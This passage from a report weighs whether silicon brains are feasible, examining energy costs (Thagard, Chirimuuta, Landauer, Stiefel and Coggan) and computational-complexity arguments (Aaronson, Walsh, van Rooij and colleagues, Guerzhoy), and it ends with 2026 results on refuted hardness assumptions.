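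The factory system divides the work by speed. One model keeps track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls the arms and hands. Timing is still a weakness in some tasks. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that operating a robot safely requires responses in less than a second. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average when identifying the right moment to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

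A robot that sorts brackets is far less capable than C-3PO, so these results don't settle Dennett's wager. But they show that an electronic digital computer can control useful physical action without simulating neurons or the molecules inside them. The robot's performance is harder to compare with a factory worker's, because Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many trials it ran, how long each took or how fast the production line was moving.

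## Energy and the dependence of thought on its material

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest supercomputer uses more than a million times as much, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, though the two do very different work. Some critics take gaps like this as a sign that thinking depends on living cells. Others accept that silicon could think in principle but expect it to need too much electricity in practice. Both objections concern premise 3, that somebody can afford to run a silicon brain at a useful speed.

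### Substrate, mechanism and medium

Philosophers sometimes treat two other terms as synonyms for substrate independence, the view that thinking depends on a system's organisation and not on its material.

Multiple realizability means that different kinds of mechanism can do the same job. A spring trap and a box with a trapdoor both catch mice, but any mousetrap has to be strong enough to hold a mouse. Medium independence removes even that kind of requirement. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985 for formal systems, such as chess, which consist of tokens and rules for manipulating them. As Williams recounts in *Two senses of medium independence*, Haugeland imagined two people playing chess from facing penthouses with 32 radio-controlled helicopters and 64 rooftops. Football is not medium independent, because the size of the field and the shape of the ball affect the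 game.

Piccinini calls a physical process medium-independent if its rules depend only on differences that many materials could display, such as the long and short signals of Morse code. To describe such a process, he starts with a mechanism and leaves out most of the details of its material. He thinks all computation is medium-independent. According to *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a common view is that any computations in the brain must therefore be medium-independent, unlike digestion.

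None of these terms says anything about cost. Helicopter chess is still chess, but a game of it would burn a lot of fuel.

### Thagard's argument from energy

In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that energy costs undermine substrate independence. His argument has four steps:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
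4. So substrate independence is false.

He supports the first premise by noting that the brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses around 20% of the body's energy. He supports the second by pointing out that neurons run on glucose and chips on electricity, and that neuromorphic chips use less energy than ordinary ones for the same task.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not be transitive (A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C). He uses the phrase to mean that changes in one thing cause important changes in another. His conclusion is also more limited than step 4 suggests. He thinks substrate independence fails in important real cases, but not always, and he doesn't think AI is impossible. He concludes only that we can't assume computers could carry out human thought processes.

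Even this limited version has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Replacing a light bulb's filament with a semiconductor greatly reduces the electricity it uses, so lighting a room depends on the material in Thagard's sense, but both bulbs light the room. A change of material could likewise alter the energy use and speed of thinking without preventing it. To reach step 4, Thagard needs the further premise that no other material can support thinking with a practical amount of energy.

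He cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the ordinary computers of the time, which he compares to the output of a nuclear power plant. That is a lot of power, but countries do build nuclear power plants. He also suggests that human brains grew about 1.5 million years ago because cooking let people get more energy from their food. This example counts against his argument, because an electricity grid could similarly provide the energy silicon needs.

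Thagard is right that not every material is suitable for thought. He observes that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful. But singularitarians need only one suitable material besides living tissue.

### Chirimuuta on what evolution could afford

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, tries to supply the premise Thagard lacks. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) asks whether another material could do the brain's work with resources that people could realistically obtain. In her terms, a system's functioning is practically medium independent if two conditions hold:

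1. A formal description of the system can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything researchers have found the system able to do.

She counts only the brain's cognitive abilities. Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials, and she uses "feasibly" to exclude speculation about unrealistic new technologies. She thinks today's digital computers meet both conditions, since engineers could probably build machines from other chemicals that do the same tasks a little less efficiently.

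She thinks the brain doesn't, because any description of it that meets one condition fails the other. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemical signals and learn at very different rates from animals. A model that tracked the relevant molecules might account for everything the brain does, but would take too much computing to run at any useful scale.

Chirimuuta argues that evolution left no adequate description in between because neurons take a lot of energy to build and run. An animal therefore benefits from getting as much signalling as possible out of each cell, and the most efficient way to do this is to use whatever the cell's molecules already do. She cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, with energy-intensive spikes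 reserved for precise timing and long distances. If the fine details of the cells made no difference to thought, the brain would be leaving much of its signalling capacity unused.

A digital computer leaves most of its capacity unused by design. Chirimuuta compares this to signalling with a forearm. If the arm can only signal "up" or "down", it conveys one bit. Its angle could convey much more, but the receiver may misread it. A computer treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and ignores differences within each range. It also needs energy for fans and other protection to keep heat from pushing a voltage into the wrong range. In exchange, the computer is highly precise and can run any program.

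Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, makes the same point with a flock of sheep. One could send messages by using electric fences to confine the sheep to certain paths and treating their positions as a code. Goats would work just as well, but the fences cost money. Alternatively, one could let the sheep roam, watch how they naturally move, and gradually develop a code based on that. This is cheaper and conveys more, but the code would stop working if goats replaced the sheep.

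Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware, and that engineering living tissue may be the only feasible way to build it. A human-like system, in her sense, would have the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and would get them by approximating whatever algorithms the brain uses. She doesn't rule out that artificial neural networks have, or will have, an "alien" form of intelligence. This concedes a lot to the singularitarians, because a silicon brain, as this report uses the term, only has to perform the tasks.

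Chirimuuta's evolutionary argument makes it likely that the brain exploits its material, but not that every detail of the material matters. A signal that depended on every molecular detail would change with each slight fever. She accepts that the need to control noise limits how much of a cell's chemistry can carry signals. Evolution did spend energy on one simple, robust code, the spike, which is nearly all-or-nothing and doesn't depend on most of what is happening in the cell. Even where the brain exploits a chemical property, a chip might get the same result by exploiting a property of silicon instead of simulating the chemistry.

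Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a model of the brain can leave out, as Chirimuuta says. She cites a study in which Anton Arkhipov and colleagues got surprisingly good results from an extremely simplified model of the cortex. She doesn't estimate how much computing a chemically detailed model would need, but suggests this as further work.

### Drayson's and Piccinini's replies

The philosopher Zoe Drayson thinks arguments like this misunderstand medium independence. According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how the brain processes information. But she argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which doesn't inherently depend on any particular physical properties, so computation in neurons is as medium-independent as computation in electronics.

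Neal Anderson and Piccinini replied to Chirimuuta's 2024 essay along similar lines. They say that every physical implementation of a computation depends on its medium, which determines how much energy each step takes and how much heat it releases. But this doesn't mean that the computation itself depends on that medium. Evolution may have found a very efficient way to implement a computation in cells, but other materials could still implement the same one. Anderson and Piccinini also deny that a computer wastes the properties it doesn't use for encoding, since many of these help keep it working. They agree with Chirimuuta that the brain is not a digital computer, and think that reproducing neural computation, rather than simulating it, requires neuromorphic chips.

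Chirimuuta considers this kind of independence empty if the alternative implementation would require "a data centre the size of Asia". Drayson and Piccinini mostly defend something close to premise 2, while Chirimuuta mostly disputes premise 3, so all three could be right.

One can even hold that only organisation matters and that only something like a cell can have the right organisation. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that one can reject the usual claims of multiple realizability and still be a functionalist (someone who thinks that what makes a state mental is the role it plays). Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Godfrey-Smith thinks it would be very hard for life to arise at any other scale. But his main concern is subjective experience, and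 he gives less reason to think that solving a problem or holding a conversation requires such processes.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum price for some kinds of computing. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. To erase a bit is to set a memory element to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states of the memory become one, and the lost distinction has to go somewhere, so it ends up as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum heat per erased bit is

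E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

A brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, could therefore power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> because he uses too low a value for the limit.

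The brain probably operates far above this minimum. Sandberg cites Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf's analysis of a simple neuron model, in which a network loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second in each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the minimum power would be 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> watts, nearly 70 billion times less than the brain uses. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since a spike may involve many other irreversible steps.

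The limit depends on temperature, not material, so it gives cells no advantage over silicon. A computer can in principle avoid it by never erasing anything, though this slows it down and complicates error correction.

### Joules per operation in a brain and a chip

The energy a brain uses per operation is its power consumption, 20 watts, divided by the number of operations it performs per second. That number is very uncertain, so the energy per operation is too.

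The figures for silicon are much better known. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors list 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on four-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> on 16-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules per four-bit operation and about 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per 16-bit operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a figure of about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per 16-bit operation for an older Nvidia chip, the H100. That figure is for the chip alone, but it suggests that much of the newer system's advantage comes from using shorter numbers.

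| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Joules per operation in the brain | Power needed at the Rubin site's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (lowest synapse count) | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.5 to 6 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's median) | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 50 to 600 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (highest synapse count) | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 5 to 60 kilowatts |
| 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> (Beniaguev's network for every neuron) | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 100 megawatts to 1.25 gigawatts |
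| 10<sup>25</sup> (Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry) | 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup> | 500 gigawatts to 6 terawatts |

Silicon is already more efficient than the brain on the lowest estimate, but 2.5 to 30 times less efficient on Carlsmith's median. These comparisons assume that the chips run at peak speed, but the *CerebroSim* run reached only about 1% of its hardware's peak. A silicon brain running at that level could need up to 100 times as much power as the table shows.

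The last row shows that a simulation can do much more work than the system it simulates. At 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup> joules, each operation would use about 1,500 times less energy than it takes to erase one bit at body temperature, so the brain can't be performing that many irreversible operations. Its molecules move and react, while a computer has to calculate where they go. If each operation erased just one bit, a perfect computer at body temperature would need 30 kilowatts to simulate a 20-watt brain in real time. This supports Chirimuuta's claim that some chemical processes take much less energy to use than to simulate.

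### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built with current semiconductor technology would need far more power than any country can generate. They estimate the amount with what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E<sub>ASI</sub> = E<sub>brain</sub> × f × G × s.

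E<sub>brain</sub> is the power one brain uses, f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work, G is the number of brains the computer has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them.

They take E<sub>brain</sub> to be 12 watts. For f, they use the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of 10 million neurons from a mouse's cortex, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts and conclude that a brain is 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> times more efficient. They multiply this by the slowdown factor of 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> to get an f of 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. They set G at 8 billion, the world's population, and s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The result is

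12 × (2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts,

or about 2% of the Sun's total output. If the machine has to surpass only one person, the answer is 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of f is wrong: 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup>, not 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>, so both results are about four times too high. This error matters little compared with the assumptions. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan set G at 8 million, reasoning that about 1% of people plan and coordinate society's activities and spend a tenth of their lives doing so. Their lowest estimate in that version was 10<sup>13</sup> watts, because they supposed that a less literal copy of the brain might be 1,000 times more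 efficient than a simulation.

The value of f matters most. The Blue Brain simulation used about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Scaled up to a human brain and run in real time, it would need about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, which is 400 million times Carlsmith's median. Stiefel and Coggan therefore assume one of the highest estimates of the computing that thought requires. If we instead use Carlsmith's median and the Rubin site's 16-bit efficiency, f falls to about 50, and a machine three times as capable as one person needs about 2 kilowatts.

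Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. They compare intelligence to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But we can calculate the work needed to move a cart, and nobody has a comparable measure for thinking. Where we can compare the energy used on a mental task, it varies enormously. Sandberg notes that sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer only microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 100-watt processor that took 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule.

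Although other tasks favour brains, that example favours computers, and it shows that the energy needed to simulate neurons is a poor guide to the energy needed to do what they do. Stiefel and Coggan's calculation is an argument against running a very detailed brain simulation on the hardware of a few years ago. To extend it to superintelligence, they would have to show that nothing simpler than such a simulation can think.

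Their choice of G is also hard to justify. Eight billion brains spend much of their energy on the same things, such as seeing, walking and understanding speech, and Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people don't produce ten times as much as one. But if G stays at 8 billion, even 600 watts per brain adds up to about 5 terawatts, or four times US generating capacity. Singularitarians who expect machines to replace all human thinking brain for brain therefore have an energy problem, even on fairly low estimates.

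### When the price becomes a barrier

The main reply to all these arguments is that people can pay for the extra energy a machine needs. An animal has to live on the food it can find, so a brain that used even a few hundred watts would starve it, but a power company can supply a data centre with a gigawatt. If a silicon brain needed 600 watts, 30 times as much as a person's brain, its electricity would cost six cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so its inefficiency would hardly matter.

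The energy needed for computation has also fallen quickly. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that bringing this down to the brain's level would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that, at the average efficiency of computers at the time, Krauss's figure implied 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The Rubin site's hardware could perform that many on between 20 and 250 megawatts. Part of the drop comes from comparing new AI hardware with an average that included many old machines, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The energy needed for a given AI task can fall even faster when the software also improves.

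Energy becomes a barrier if a silicon brain needs more power than anyone can supply. At the Rubin site's efficiency, a gigawatt supports between 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith gives only about a 5% chance that a brain-like model would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. At 1% of peak speed, though, the same gigawatt might support as few as 10<sup>19</sup>, which is within a range he considers fairly plausible. A simulation of cell chemistry would be out of reach, since it could need up to five times the generating capacity of the United States. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the simulation's requirement would fall from 6 terawatts to one gigawatt in about 26 years, but the trend may not last that long.

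A silicon brain can cost more to run than it is worth well before it reaches the limits of the power supply. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws 1.25 gigawatts uses $125,000 worth of electricity an hour. A government might pay that for a mind that could do something no person can, but not for one that only matches an office worker. Such a machine also could not fit inside a robot, though the robot could communicate with it by radio if the delay was short enough.

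The later premises require enough power for more than one machine. If silicon brains need 50 to 600 watts each, a gigawatt could run between 1.6 million and 20 million of them, enough for a very large research community. If each needs as much power as Beniaguev's networks, a gigawatt could run at most ten, and perhaps none.

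## Computational complexity and the search for the right program

The speed and energy estimates so far all assume that somebody already has a program that thinks. Critics have attacked that assumption using computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with its size. Some suspect that any thinking program would take impossibly long to run, while others suspect that an efficient one exists but would take impossibly long to find. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a version of the second idea, in which a program could simulate the brain efficiently but no human could write it.

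### Polynomial and exponential growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, such as finding the shortest route through n cities for any n. Theorists study how the number of steps needed to answer them grows with n. Suppose a computer performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, and has an hour to finish.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n in an hour | Largest n on a computer a million times faster |
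|---|---|---|
| n<sup>2</sup> | 60 billion | 60 trillion |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 15 million | 1.5 billion |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 71 | 91 |

The first two rows show polynomial growth and the third shows exponential growth. The faster computer can handle problems hundreds or thousands of times larger with a polynomial algorithm, but only 20 units larger with the exponential one.

Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. The rule has obvious exceptions. As Aaronson points out, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n<sup>10000</sup>. But such cases are rare enough that theorists have become comfortable with the rule.

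### NP-hard problems and worst cases

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, for example. Another problem in NP, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

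A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, P and NP would be the same class. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that they are different, but nobody has proved it.

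NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case. An algorithm that quickly solved all but one in a billion 3-SAT formulas would not count as efficient, even though it would satisfy most users. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives several examples of hard problems being solved in practice. Researchers have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Programs for solving satisfiability problems are standard tools in computer security. So an NP-hard task may still be easy in the cases people care about, and a nearly perfect answer may not take much computation.

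### The lookup table

A machine could hold typed conversations by consulting a table that lists every possible conversation up to some maximum length, each with the reply a particular person would make. After each message, the machine would look up the conversation so far and print the reply. It would pass Turing's conversation test without doing anything we would normally call reasoning.

Aaronson uses this table to show that computability alone can't rule out a machine that passes the test. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at 10<sup>20</sup> bits, so the table is finite and a computer could in principle store it. In practice, the table is too large to store. Even a conversation limited to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has 2<sup>1000</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, possible exchanges, while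 the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

Anyone who thinks machines could never pass the test must therefore argue about resources. According to Aaronson, they would need to claim that every program that passes requires time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The table would then be more or less the best possible program. He knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and sees little hope of proving it, since mathematicians can't yet prove even that P and NP differ.

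The brain is evidence against the claim. People hold conversations using about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, and talking for an hour doesn't require an exponentially larger brain than talking for a minute. The claim could still be true if simulating a brain took exponentially more work than the brain does, which would mean the extended Church–Turing thesis failed for brains.

If people could solve NP-hard problems efficiently, we would have good reason to suspect such a failure. But finding the prime factors of a large number is a problem in NP, and people are worse at it than computers. When complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean it is at least as hard for people as for machines.

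Aaronson leaves open the possibility that people are better than computers at special cases with a higher-level pattern. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole. The satisfiability programs of 2011, given the same fact as a logical formula, would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. He suggests that people might also keep an advantage at proving Fermat's Last Theorem and, "ironically", designing faster computer algorithms.

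### Does complexity limit superhuman machines?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses computational complexity to challenge the later premises of the singularity argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he accepts that machines will surpass people, and predicts that this will happen within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth will follow, partly because even exponential improvements in computers "are no match for computational complexity". If a problem of size n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, doubling computing speed every year increases the n a machine can handle in a given time by only one a year. The gain is even smaller if the number of steps grows faster than exponentially. Undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, remain undecidable on any ordinary computer.

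Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine will be unable to approximate the answers to some problems.

Branwen answers a broader version of the argument, in which most important tasks are intractable, so the best possible machine will solve only slightly larger problems than we do and gain only slightly more from solving them. Chess and Go are computationally hard in this sense, yet machines play both far better than people. An algorithm can compute an approximate answer, use random choices that leave a small chance of error, or exploit the structure of the cases that actually arise.

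Sometimes the problem can be avoided. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker can follow barcodes its owner has put on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as how fast the hardware runs. Two machines may face the same exponential growth while one is a million times faster, and a small advantage may be enough to win a competition. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in general, since they would only need better heuristics than evolution gave us.

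In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy replies to Walsh point by point. He agrees that undecidable problems will remain undecidable, but says that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers, or machines that exceed Turing's limits, could avoid most of the restrictions. Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-hard problems, and no known physics allows a machine to exceed Turing's limits.

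Walsh is right that complexity limits what any machine can do. On a task that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, with no useful shortcuts, a superintelligence with a million times our computing power would be barely ahead of us. Breaking a well-designed code may be such a task. But human brains are subject to the same limits, and complexity theory doesn't show that the limit in science, engineering or persuasion is just above human level. To argue that machines could not far surpass us in those fields, Walsh would have to show that people already use nearly the best possible heuristics.

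### Turing's thousand years

The difficulty of finding a program is a separate matter, which Turing raised in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he considered the objection that people can't be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. He replied that failing to find such laws doesn't show that they don't exist. If it did, we should also be able to predict a machine's behaviour after watching it for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any 16-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to a new number.

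Trying all 10<sup>16</sup> possible inputs at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. In a thousand years, an observer could try about 16 billion of them, fewer than two in a million.

Turing used the example to defend the view that people might be machines, but it also suggests an obstacle to building such a machine. If nobody can infer a tiny program from its behaviour, inferring the brain's program from human behaviour looks hopeless. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij showed mathematically that inferring the cognitive processes behind behaviour is intractable, and in some cases uncomputable, even with complete and error-free data.

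However, Turing's observer sees only the program's answers, while neuroscientists can also look inside the brain. His program's answers also had no pattern an observer could detect, whereas people predict one another's behaviour fairly well every day. And a silicon brain doesn't need to run the same program as a human brain, since many other programs may perform the same tasks.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

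The most ambitious argument that nobody can find the program is a theorem by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who uses machine learning to try to produce human-like behaviour under highly idealised conditions. They argue that if the task is intractable for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

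Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal version of her task, which the theorem calls AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it. She must find a program A, no longer than K symbols, such that

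Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are suitable, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial, such as 1/n<sup>2</sup>. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

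The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would provide a fast method for another. The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, concerns examples that pair a string of bits x with a single bit y. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, even randomised ones. The reduction works like this:

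1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
2. Give the examples to a supposedly fast learner for AI-by-Learning.
3. Test the program it returns on new examples.
4. If the program clearly beats guessing, a predictive program exists. If many attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.

A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learner exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

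### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The theorem shows that no learner succeeds on all of those distributions. But Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only on the human one, which might be easy to learn.

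If the proof established its stated conclusion, it would also establish false ones. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. A similar substitution would lead to the conclusion that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

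Guerzhoy also draws a comparison with satisfiability. The general problem is NP-hard, but formulas with only two alternatives in each condition are easy to solve, so showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula.

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important to restrict the distributions to those a computer can sample efficiently. The restriction is natural, since brains produce behaviour quickly. But he replies that it still admits distributions quite unlike human behaviour, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, a formula designed to scramble its input beyond recognition. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their conclusion.

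One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps. No learner will predict the result of encrypting a message with a secret key if the data leave out the key, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that thinks.

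A successful proof would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to specify the distribution in question. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No method is best for every problem, but one whose bias suits a problem can learn it quickly. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure that suits natural images.

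The objection succeeds against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. Their argument still supports the narrower claim that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have long believed. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and it may not be.

### Have brains already solved the problem?

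The theorem is about finding the program, so the existence of human brains does not refute it. A brain shows that something the size of a melon can run such a program and produce human behaviour in real time.

Evolution did find such a program. But a problem can be intractable in general and still have cases that a search can solve, particularly one involving countless organisms over billions of years. In 1972, the logician Kurt Gödel doubted that the laws of physics could have formed a human body from randomly distributed particles within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, but he adds that complexity theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve. Evolution's success therefore shows that a search can work, but it doesn't show that engineers would have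 the resources for a similar one.

Children are a better counterexample. A child learns to behave like a person in less than 20 years, from a limited sample of other people's behaviour. If no process could learn the actual distribution of human behaviour in a reasonable time, children couldn't either. A defender of the theorem can reply that evolution has already shaped the child's brain, and that finding this starting point is the hard part. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it concedes Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias, because it implies that a learner with the right bias can feasibly learn human behaviour.

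No one yet knows how hard it is to find a suitable starting point. Kurzweil estimates that the brain's genetic design takes up 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits. There are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> strings of that length, so blind search is hopeless. But engineers can study brains, keep partial successes and improve on them, so the number of possible programs is a poor guide to how long their search will take.

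### The hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Most claims that a problem is hard depend on unproven assumptions, which theorists believe mainly because many people have looked for faster algorithms and failed. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several of these assumptions.

Two of them concerned problems that are already tractable. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) means finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Theorists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992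 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in the proof-verification language Lean.

Both problems reduce to finding selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Calculating each entry separately repeats a lot of work, but calculating the whole product produces many unneeded entries. The new algorithm shares intermediate results among the needed entries and skips results that contribute only to the others. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a simpler version, in which the basic step obtains each entry by adding six shared products and subtracting one used only for that entry.

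Theorists had devised the reductions to show that the matrix problem was hard. But a reduction is also an algorithm, so once the matrix problem became easier, 3SUM and shortest paths did too.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell later in the month. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>εn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε greater than zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026), in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published another the next day. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, both algorithms take

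2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε.

| Assumption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3SUM needs about n<sup>2</sup> steps | Refuted: n<sup>1.9992</sup> is enough |
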